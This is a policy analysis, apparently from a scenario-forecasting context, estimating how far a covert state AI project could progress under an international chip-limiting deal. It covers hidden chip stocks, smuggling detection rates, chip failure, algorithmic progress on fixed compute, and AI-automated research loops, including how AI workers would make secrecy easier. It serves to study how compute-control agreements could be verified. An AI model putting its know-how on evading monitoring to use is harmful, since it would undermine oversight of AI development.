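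Epoch assumes that a quarter of smuggling becomes known. If the same were true of a covert project's purchases, a project that gathered 1.5 million H100-equivalents would leave evidence of about 375,000. A state might be more careful than commercial smugglers, but it would have to be much more careful to avoid suspicion altogether.

China's total stock of AI chips also limits how many a secret project could start with. If 660,000 H100-equivalents was a third of that stock, China had about 2 million at the end of 2025. A secret project with 500,000, the top of MIRI's range, would have needed a quarter of the country's AI computing power when its companies were already short of chips. That was implausibly high for a deal signed then, unless the government was willing to set back its own AI industry. By 2029, 500,000 could be a small part of China's stock.

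### Turning chips into training runs

To show what a hidden stock could do, one can ask how long it would take to repeat a known training run. The figures in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, put an H100's speed at about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, so suppose they reach 40% of that speed. In the 31.6 million seconds of a year, one chip then performs:

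990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.25 × 10²² operations

A stock of 500,000 performs about 6 × 10²⁷ operations a year, and a stock of 10,000 about 1.25 × 10²⁶. The largest published estimate of training compute in September 2025 was 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4. The larger stock could match that in about a month, while the smaller one would need about four years. The table adds the AI Futures Project's median and two other models from Epoch AI's data.

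| Hidden H100-equivalents | Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴) | GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵) | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 days | 6 months | 4 years |
| 500,000 | 8 hours | 4 days | 1 month |
| 1,500,000 | 3 hours | 31 hours | 10 days |

The choice of model makes a large difference. Grok 4 seems to have used its computation inefficiently. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher on Epoch's index with about an eighth of the computation, though Epoch marks the figures for both models as speculative. If GPT-5 is the better guide to what a frontier model needed in 2025, even a project at the low end of MIRI's range could have repeated its training run in half a year.

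The table also assumes that every chip works on the final run and that the run succeeds on the first attempt. A project that gave a quarter of its chips to the final run and used the rest for experiments and for running models would need four times as long. Training Grok 4 would then take sixteen years with 10,000 chips and four months with 500,000, and four months would hardly constrain a state project.

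Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones could cut the times in the table by up to half. An H100 performs twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, and frontier developers commonly use them, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the American think tank IFP.

H100-equivalents can be a misleading measure of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak 8-bit speeds, but a chip's peak speed can be far above the speed it achieves in practice. IFP reports that Huawei's chips are less reliable than American ones and that their software is prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters. A hidden stock of Huawei chips might therefore fall well short of 40% utilisation. The speed of running a finished model usually depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than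 on how fast it calculates, so H100-equivalents are a better guide to how quickly a project could train a model than to how many copies it could run.

### Wear, obsolescence and resupply

MIRI knows of no good estimate of how long AI chips last, and the chips are too new for anyone to have seen how they age. By October 2025, Nvidia had shipped about 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, according to Epoch AI. The first H100s date from 2022, so none of these chips had been in use for five years.

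The failure rate makes a large difference over a long deal. If 5% of the remaining chips fail each year, a stock of 500,000 falls to about 300,000 after ten years. If 20% fail each year, it falls to about 54,000. Without replacements, the stock can also perform only a limited number of operations before all the chips fail. Each chip provides an average of about four and a half years of work at a 20% failure rate and nearly twenty at 5%.

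At the higher failure rate, a small project could do little more than one large training run. If a fifth of its chips failed each year, a project with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need ten years instead of four to match Grok 4's training run, and would have about 1,000 chips left when it finished. A project with 500,000 could still do the equivalent of 56 such runs over the life of its chips, most of them in the first few years.

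Chips that still work keep their original speed, but they become obsolete as faster ones are released. IFP found that developers have kept using each generation of chips for frontier training for roughly four years. It expects this period to shorten now that Nvidia releases about one generation a year. In December 2025, though, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips.

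How much aging chips hurt a covert project depends on the deal. Under a halt, the project's target stays where it was, so old chips are no worse for reaching it. Under a moving ceiling, declared developers keep buying better chips and may adapt their methods to them. IFP calculates that a Hopper-generation H200 delivers about 70% as much training performance per dollar as Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 when training uses 8-bit numbers. If developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers, which only the Blackwell chips can process directly, the figure falls to about 20%. A covert project with older chips could read about a 4-bit method but not get its full benefit.

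All of this assumes that the project gets no new chips. To keep 500,000 H100-equivalents working, it would need 100,000 replacements a year if 20% failed annually, or 25,000 if 5% did. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents. Chip failures therefore help protect a deal only if monitoring of new chips works much better than export controls have. MIRI thinks it would, because so few factories make advanced chips. China's own factories could not easily supply the replacements. IFP expected them to produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026, and a secret project could take only part of that without anyone noticing.

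### Why the date of the deal matters

Training runs grow along with the world's stock of chips, so a covert project with the same hidden stock would take longer to match the largest run if the deal came later. *Compute Forecast* predicted in 2025 that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. Growth through 2025 was close to that rate. If the largest training run grows tenfold while the stock grows from 20 million to 200 million, it will use 5 × 10²⁷ operations by the start of 2029. The times a covert project would need to match it change as follows.

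| Hidden H100-equivalents | Deal at the end of 2025 | Deal at the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years | 40 years |
| 150,000 | 3 months | 2.7 years |
| 500,000 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1,500,000 | 10 days | 3 months |

If the number of hidden chips stays the same, a three-year delay makes the project's task take ten times as long. But a later deal would probably also leave more chips hidden. The AI Futures Project's median estimate of 1.5 million hidden chips is 0.75% of the world's stock in 2029, and the same share at the end of 2025 would have been 150,000. In both cases the task takes about three months. Delay makes hidden chips less useful only if inspectors can hold down their number while the world's total grows.

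A later deal also starts with better models and more organisations that have them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A government could draw on the weights, code and staff behind each of those models. A covert project that held one of them would not have to repeat the old frontier's training run, however long that would take according to the table. One of Plan A's planners says that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins only after companies have an automated coder, meaning AI good enough that a developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the scenario, the deal begins a year before that, and the planner would prefer it to begin even earlier.

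## Estimating algorithmic progress on few chips

A covert project that cannot add chips can advance its AI only as fast as it improves its methods and data. Estimates of how fast the AI industry improves them range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. They vary partly because the evidence is thin and partly because researchers have measured different things under the same name. All the estimates also come from years when companies were adding chips quickly, so none applies directly to a project with a fixed stock.

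### How researchers measure the rate

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training computation needed to reach a given capability. To track it over several years, they need each model's release date, capability and training computation. Companies often keep the training computation secret. Leading models also master most tests within a year or two, so few tests provide scores over a long period. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies first among its unknowns.

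The standard figure of about threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They began with a known formula for a model's error in predicting text, in which one part of the error shrinks as the model gets more parameters, another shrinks as it trains on more text, and a third never goes away. They then let each parameter and each word count for more each year, and looked for the yearly increase that best fitted the data. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

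The main weakness is that the formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. One of the paper's authors calls this clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and relays a criticism that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the interval widens to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. The study also covers only pre-training, the first and main stage of training, so it misses later gains from teaching models to reason.

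The choice of test can also distort the estimated rate. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that early models soon pass an easy test when trained with more computation, which makes better methods look unimportant. On a hard test, an early model might need an enormous amount of computation, so better methods seem to explain nearly all the improvement.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reduced this problem by combining 38 tests into one scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models. On their scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. To separate better methods from bigger training runs, they fitted this relation:

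capability = *s* × ln(training computation) + *b*

Here *s* is how much capability increases with extra computation, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *s* comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share their methods and differ mainly in how much computation Meta used to train them. The average across generations was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly efficiency gain was e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

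This result depends heavily on *s*, which the researchers estimated from only twelve Llama models. The three generations separately imply gains of five, four and twenty times a year. Allowing for statistical error, the range widens to between one (no progress) and fifty. The researchers are suspicious of the twentyfold figure, which comes from Llama 3.1, but found no good reason to drop it.

Their scale also gives a more direct clue about a project with fixed chips. If training computation had stayed constant, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 points a year. Leading models gained 0.55 points a year, so a little over half of the progress would have remained. This assumes that researchers would still have found the same improvements, but they found them with a growing supply of chips for experiments.

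MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much higher rate with a simpler method. It uses models from 2023 to 2025, taking their training computation from Epoch AI's database and measuring their capability with an index that averages ten tests. For each of several capability levels, it identifies the first model to reach that level and then every later model that reached it with less computation than any before. A line through these models shows how fast the required computation fell. The median rate across the lines was 16-fold a year, and an average using the author's own weights was 57-fold. The author's overall judgement, which also draws on other studies, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

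Because the method always selects the model that used the least training computation, one underestimate of that computation can set the whole trend. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic objected that Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, which used a lot of computation for their quality, were driving the results. The author removed both and still got a median of 16-fold a year and an average of 44-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the rate too high, partly because developers tune newer models more closely to the tests. The author forecast that the computation needed for one particular score would fall 20-fold in the following year, and the critic forecast about 13-fold.

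Other recent figures are closer to the older one. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes lists an Epoch AI estimate that implies a halving time of 8 months, a guess by Amodei that implies 6, and a study of prices that implies 7½. The price study tracked what people pay to run open-weight models that reach a given score, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. On a test of graduate-level science questions, it found a gain of 3.2 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. But it measured the cost of running models, which can fall faster or slower than the cost of training them. In Epoch AI's survey, the author guesses a gain of tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and says his guess might change from one day to the next.

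### Catching up is easier than going first

MIRI's figures describe catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reproduce an existing capability. A covert project that has the best pre-deal model has already caught up. Its further progress depends on how fast new methods can raise the best capability anyone has reached, which is harder to estimate because nobody has trained the models needed to measure it.

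Developers behind the frontier know that the goal is reachable, and they can distil a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the capability of Google's BERT model using 3% of the training computation, but such savings don't advance the frontier.

An effect in the other direction is possible if extra computation helps very little at the frontier, because a leader's progress would then depend more on better methods than a follower's would. MIRI's author raises this possibility but doubts that returns to computation fall so steeply on practical tasks.

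Ho and colleagues' scale allows a rough test of whether catch-up rates could hold at the frontier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. With *s* at 0.168, this growth adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 points a year. The table adds the gain from better methods at several assumed rates. Leading models actually gained 0.55 points a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

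| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Points from better methods | Points from more computation | Total points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×3 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| ×6 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| ×10 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| ×16 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| ×60 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.96 |

Rates from threefold to tenfold fit the observed progress, while rates of 16-fold and 60-fold would have made it faster. The test can't completely exclude the higher rates, because it relies on the same uncertain *s*. If *s* is 0.12, the Llama 3.1 value, a twentyfold rate would fit too.

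Policy papers sometimes combine both kinds of rate in one range. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year and warns that small, unmonitored clusters could eventually train catastrophically dangerous models. The top of that range is a catch-up rate, which would apply only after somebody had built such a model and others could copy it. Under a moving ceiling, though, catch-up rates matter to a covert project because declared companies keep producing new models that it can imitate.

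### How much progress depends on chips

The industry's methods at the frontier probably improve by a factor of three to ten each year. Whether a covert project could sustain that pace with a small, fixed stock of chips depends on how much computing power it takes to find better methods.

In defending its treaty, MIRI cites early work on recent research and engineering innovations. About two-thirds of these innovations were developed on hardware with less computing speed than 16 H100s, and about two-thirds used fewer than 10²² operations for their experiments. MIRI concludes that its treaty's chip limits would stop only around a third of algorithmic innovation.

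A covert project would have far more computing power than that. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10²² operations in 42 minutes. If half of them ran only experiments, they could complete about 6,000 of this size in a year.

MIRI warns that the research has many caveats. The two-thirds figure is a share of innovations, so a small adjustment counts as much as a new network design. A list of successes may also leave out the computation that researchers used on ideas that failed. The research also doesn't cover how much computation it takes to test ideas at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas disappoint at that scale.

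*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the most valuable innovations improve efficiency more in larger training runs. By Epoch AI's account, the paper compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. When the estimate was extended to 10²³ operations, the full set of improvements raised efficiency more than 20,000-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. Most of the gain came from the switch to transformers and from a later discovery, called Chinchilla scaling, about how much text to use for a model of a given size. The many other innovations examined added little.

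This finding means that measured rates of algorithmic progress can include gains that come from larger training runs rather than new discoveries. Suppose developers adopt the transformer and then make their training runs thirty times larger over the next few years. The transformer's advantage over the old design rises from 6-fold to 26-fold. An analyst would record a fourfold improvement in methods, although nobody had discovered anything new. A covert project that adopted the same design but couldn't enlarge its training runs would miss that fourfold gain.

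The evidence for such a large effect is still thin. The experiments went up to 10¹⁸ operations, and those on the LSTM stayed below 10¹⁷, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on extrapolating the trend across five more powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues took their estimate of how much better data contributed from earlier literature instead of testing it, and left out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

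*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes most frontier progress to computation. Over the period it covers, training computation at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, while the methods all developers shared became 7.5 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, shared methods supplied about a fifth of the combined growth. But developers differed by up to 61-fold in the computation they needed to reach the same capability. A covert project that grew out of a weaker developer would therefore have a lot of room to improve before it had to discover anything nobody else knew.

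Some evidence suggests that progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5 times a year, though for a fixed target that is tiny by current standards. Epoch AI similarly compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's later gpt-oss-20b, which took the same amount of training computation but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. This implies an efficiency gain of two to five times a year. Epoch AI also observes that models improved over a recent year in which training computation barely grew, and thinks better data is the most likely reason.

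These cases show that a training run of fixed size can keep getting better, but not that a laboratory of fixed size can keep finding the improvements. Researchers across the industry found them while using more chips each year, and the small models may have learned from the outputs of larger ones. The data was also expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic is in the billions of dollars.

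### If chips are the only input to research

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tie progress to chips more closely than anyone else. They study the time horizon, a measure from the research group METR of how long a software task, in human working time, an AI system can complete in half of its attempts. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while the computing power OpenAI used for research and training also grew exponentially.

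In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and research improves algorithmic efficiency, *A*, at a rate that depends on the computing power available for experiments, *E*:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*ᵖ / *A*ʳ

A larger *p* means extra experiments help more, and a larger *r* means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as methods improve. If *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at *p*/*r* times that rate. The time horizon then grows in proportion to computing power, so halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon. If computing power stops growing, progress in methods eventually slows towards zero.

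The result follows from the assumption that experiments are the only input to research, so in this model no number of researchers, human or artificial, can make up for missing chips. Whitfill and colleagues chose the assumption because it is plausible and simple, and they acknowledge that it rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. They checked the other half of their model, the link between training computation and time horizon, on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The fit was good, but this check does not test the assumption about research inputs.

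An appendix adds human researchers to the equation. Halving the growth of computing power then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. This calculation concerns a company that keeps adding both chips and people, so the small difference doesn't show that staff matter little in general. The same numbers give researchers two-thirds of the weight in producing new methods and experiments one-third, which makes a large difference for a project with few chips and plenty of good researchers.

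The decline towards zero can also take a long time. Whitfill and colleagues put *p*/*r* at about 0.95, based on estimates for OpenAI. If *p* is 1, *r* is also close to 1, and a project with constant resources improves its efficiency by roughly the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. If such a project gains 30% in the first year, it is four times as efficient after ten years. If its efficiency grew by a constant 30% a year, it would be almost fourteen times as efficient.

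### A new kind of AI that needs few chips

All these rates describe the gradual improvement of neural networks, mostly language models. Steven Byrnes thinks human-level general AI depends instead on a new paradigm, which he expects to come from researchers who work with toy models and publish their results openly. Once they have developed it, he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. If he is right, 10,000 hidden chips would be more than enough, and the measured rates would be irrelevant.

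A reader raised a similar worry with the AI Futures Project, about a covert team rushing to develop a brain-like design. One of the planners replied that sudden improvements that work with far less than frontier computing power have been rare. People have had a long time to think about brain-like designs and have not succeeded, which suggests that the problem is hard. The planner would worry more if there were reason to expect much more effort on it under Plan A than before, and acknowledged that advances in neuroscience might make it easier.

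The history of the transformer supports parts of both arguments. Its advantage over the LSTM was already sixfold at 10¹⁵ operations, which one H100 performs in about three seconds, so a shortage of chips would not have kept a small team from noticing it. But a sixfold advantage in a tiny experiment doesn't show which of many promising ideas will transform the field, and the transformer became valuable because companies then trained it on vastly more chips. Byrnes's argument requires an advance whose benefits don't depend on that growth in computing power, and measured progress in language models includes no clear example.

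A low base rate still leaves some risk over a long deal. If the whole field would make one discovery of this kind every ten years, and a covert team has a tenth of the field's chance of making it, the team would have about a 10% chance over ten years. Both inputs are guesses, but a risk of this size would matter to anyone who believes a single covert superintelligence could be fatal. The risk is too small to raise the middle estimate of a project's yearly progress.

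Byrnes expects the discovery to come from people who publish, so his argument is most troubling for a deal that restricts large data centres but leaves small-scale research open. Under such a deal, a covert project would get the new paradigm from the literature. If small-scale research were also banned, the project would have to find the paradigm on its own.

### Low, middle and high rates

Threefold a year is a reasonable starting estimate of the industry's own rate of algorithmic progress. Studies of prediction error, running costs and time horizons all give roughly this figure, and the higher estimates probably include more gains from imitation and larger training runs. The rates below assume a project with as many good researchers as a leading company. They leave out any slowdown from secrecy and any speedup from AI systems that do research.

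One of Plan A's planners estimates that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal, even if the state prepared well. If research depended only on experiments, and progress were proportional to them, the project would make a thirtieth of the industry's progress on a logarithmic scale. A threefold yearly gain would then shrink to a factor of 3^(1/30), or about 1.04.

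If experiments have a weight of only one third, a thirtyfold cut in experiments slows research to about a third of its pace, and efficiency initially grows 1.43-fold a year. Growth then slows as ideas become harder to find. With *r* close to 1, efficiency grows about 4.6-fold in ten years, an average of 1.16-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, estimates of how quickly research runs into diminishing returns are very uncertain, so 1.3, about halfway between 1.16 and 1.43, is a reasonable yearly rate to use.

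For the high rate, suppose that the two-thirds of innovations that needed few chips also produced two-thirds of the progress, and that ideas don't become noticeably harder to find. The yearly gain is then a factor of 3^(2/3), or about 2.1.

| Case | Yearly gain in efficiency | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Low | ×1.05 | Research depends almost entirely on experiments |
| Middle | ×1.3 | Researchers matter more than experiments, and ideas become harder to find |
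| High | ×2 | Most progress needs few chips, and ideas keep coming at the old pace |

These figures are judgements based on a few disputed parameters, and they depend a good deal on the rate assumed for the industry. If the true rate is sixfold, the same reasoning gives about 1.06, 1.5 and 3.3. The number of chips matters less, since with a tenth as many the middle case would start at 1.18 a year instead of 1.43.

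Even the low rate would slowly narrow the gap under a halt, as long as the project's chips kept working. If a fifth of the chips were lost each year, the project would need a 1.25-fold annual gain to offset the loss, which the middle rate would barely provide. Under Plan A with 67% leakage, the project would need a 2.3-fold annual gain to gain ground. The high rate is enough if the industry's pace is sixfold, but not if it is threefold.

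## Estimating how much of the research AI could do

The yearly gains of 1.05, 1.3 and 2 assume that people do the research, so they could be too low if AI systems can do some of it. A government with a pre-deal model can run as many copies as its chips allow. If those copies could do the work of good researchers, a lack of human experts would no longer hold the project back. But experiments would still need chips, and chips running the copies can't run experiments at the same time.

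### How large an AI workforce could be

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large a research staff one company could run on its existing chips. OpenAI can generate around 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes the AI is as good as a human expert and costs about as much to run as today's systems.

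A covert project with a thirtieth of OpenAI's capacity could run 10,000 such researchers on 1.5% of its chips, or on 15% if each one needed ten times as many tokens. This workforce would be about twice the technical staff of today's top AI companies, and the project would still have most of its chips for experiments. If AI reaches expert level, experiments will therefore become scarce long before researchers do.

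Fewer people would also need to know about the project. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that this would make secrecy much easier, since a very small human team would probably be enough to direct thousands of AI workers.

Current models aren't at that level. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" about a future system that designs and develops its own successor without human help.

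### The feedback loop

AI research can feed back on itself in four steps:

1. A project uses its best model to do research.
2. The research produces more efficient methods.
3. With these methods, the same chips can train a better model or run more copies of the old one.
4. The larger or more capable AI workforce does more research.

Ideas also become harder to find as methods improve. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency adds enough research to produce the next doubling at least as quickly. Chan and colleagues express this with an equation that has the same form as the one Whitfill and colleagues use for experiments. If *A* is the efficiency of the project's methods and *L* is the amount of research labour:

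growth rate of *A* ∝ *L*ᵐ / *A*ⁿ

Here *m* measures how much extra labour helps, and *n* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, *L* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*ᵐ⁻ⁿ. Progress speeds up if *m* is greater than *n*, stays steady if they are equal, and slows down if *m* is smaller. The ratio *m*/*n* is the return to research effort, and the loop sustains itself if that ratio is at least 1.

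Chan and colleagues take their estimates of the return from work by Ho and Whitfill on three subfields of AI. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide. The widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7, and two of the three intervals include values below 1. With the average central values of *m* and *n*, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Progress at a leading company would then become ten times faster within about a year and a half, if nothing else slowed it.

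The table shows how much the return matters over a long deal. It assumes the first doubling takes a year in every case. For the fixed human staff and for returns of 0.7 and 1, *n* is 1.

| Who does the research | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to become 32 times as efficient | Time to become 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human staff | 2 times | 31 years | about 1,000 years |
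| AI, return of 0.7 | 1.23 times | 8 years | 30 years |
| AI, return of 1 | the same | 5 years | 10 years |
| AI, return of 1.4 | 0.76 times | 3.1 years | 3.9 years |

A loop too weak to sustain itself would still be far better for a covert project than a fixed human staff. The table also omits the jump in speed when AI first takes over the research. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* cites a calculation in which a developer with a return of only 0.7, and no additional chips, makes 3.5 years' worth of progress in the first year after full automation. That developer starts with a leading company's chips, so a covert project would probably get a smaller jump. But it might still progress quickly even if an intelligence explosion is impossible.

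### What a fixed stock of chips does to the loop

Most estimates of the return come from years when companies were adding chips quickly, as do the rates of human-led progress. Chan and colleagues therefore expect the return to be lower for a developer with a fixed stock of chips.

The middle estimate of human-led progress uses weights of two-thirds for researchers and one-third for experiments. Suppose that doubling both would double research output and that *n* is 1, so that the return is exactly 1. If a project with these weights doubles its AI labour but can't run more experiments, its output rises only 1.59-fold and the return falls to 0.67, so each doubling of efficiency takes 26% longer than the last.

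More efficient methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, which solves this problem if useful experiments can stay the same size while the models they inform become more capable. If experiments have to grow in step with the final training run, the gain disappears, because better methods reduce the compute needed for both in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues say the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion in this case. Nobody knows how quickly experiments need to grow as models become more capable.

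Forecasters disagree about how much AI progress would speed up if a company's staff worked faster, even if the company had plenty of chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if all staff worked about five times as fast. It interprets the AI Futures Project's forecasting model as implying that they would need to work about eight times as fast. Anthropic's own estimate works out at around forty times, which Redwood Research considers far too high. A covert project would have fewer chips per worker, so it would probably gain less from the same increase in working speed.

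An experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe somewhat supports the pessimists. Researchers asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors' labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run, and newer models may get further.

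AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. If AI can make the steps behind half the cost of training more efficient but not the rest, even eliminating the first half entirely would only double overall efficiency. A covert project could therefore gain quickly for a year and then slow down. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts similar limits throughout AI research, with more waste and repetition as developers add agents, and so expects progress to be closer to linear than explosive.

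The opposing view is that clever experiments can replace large ones. Developers already use very small training runs to predict how larger ones will behave, and a big AI workforce could improve those predictions. That workforce could also move to research that needs more thought and fewer chips. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gives this as a reason to expect faster progress than their model predicts.

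Cunningham and colleagues also argue that the best-known methods may work best in large training runs because companies expected to have more chips every year and looked for methods that would use them. A developer that expected to have the same chips for ten years would have a reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This argument is plausible, and it matters more for a covert project than for any company today. But no one has yet used a large AI workforce to search for such methods, so any estimate of the gain is a guess.

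More labour also can't remove all the waiting. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, and a project with few chips might need longer. It could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model instead of starting again, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much that approach can improve a model.

### The evidence from 2026

Companies report that AI does a rapidly growing share of their work. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, where leading means completing the work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. This share also doesn't measure how much faster the company makes progress. If people would otherwise have done that 26% and now spend their time on the rest, the same staff can do at most 1.35 times as much. The gain could be larger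 if Claude also does useful work that the company would never have hired anyone to do.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated research intern. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes it as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company is also working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A covert project with copies of the intern would have a lot of help with engineering but would still need people to choose the research.

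Attempts to automate whole research projects have had mixed results. Chan and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference, so this is only an early proof of concept. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of four autonomous research attempts (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) that found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution.

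AI seems to have sped up research moderately overall so far. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how close companies are to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product must exceed 1:

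- the return to research, which they put at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year
- the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which is the main unknown
- the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, which they put at 6.5

The productivity gain from AI must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive by 2026. If AI had not made them any more productive at the start, their productivity rose by about 9% for each point. To reach the threshold, it would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same period.

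The 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their own gains. It also measures engineers' work, which is only part of research. If labour has a weight of two-thirds, total research effort rose by about 6% for each point.

But the threshold is uncertain too. One guess, which covers all stages of training, is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. In that case, the threshold falls to about 7%, and current systems would be close to it. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues, writing in September, agree that companies have not crossed the threshold but think the newest systems are probably approaching it.

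These results suggest that a covert project starting with 2026 models would progress modestly faster than human-led research. They are much less informative about a project starting with 2029 models.

### How the start date changes the estimate

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the automation of AI research into stages. The superhuman AI researcher comes after the automated coder and also matches the best human's research taste, which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. The forecasters expect further gains in coding to matter less and less, because developers won't have enough chips to test all the code they can produce. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, which would matter even more to a covert project than to a company because the covert project could run so few.

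A rough calculation shows how the date of a deal affects such a project. It starts from the middle rate of human-led progress, 1.3-fold a year. It then assumes that AI makes the staff work 1.5 times as fast if the deal begins three years before the automated coder, 5 times as fast if it begins one year before, and 40 times as fast if it begins afterwards. The 1.5 figure is within the 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a 2026 METR survey, but the other two are assumptions.

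To convert working speed into progress, the calculation assumes that the pace of progress doubles each time working speed rises fivefold (Redwood Research's guess) or fortyfold (Anthropic's estimate). If the staff works five times as fast, progress is twice as fast under Redwood Research's guess, and the yearly gain rises from 1.3 to 1.3², or about 1.7.

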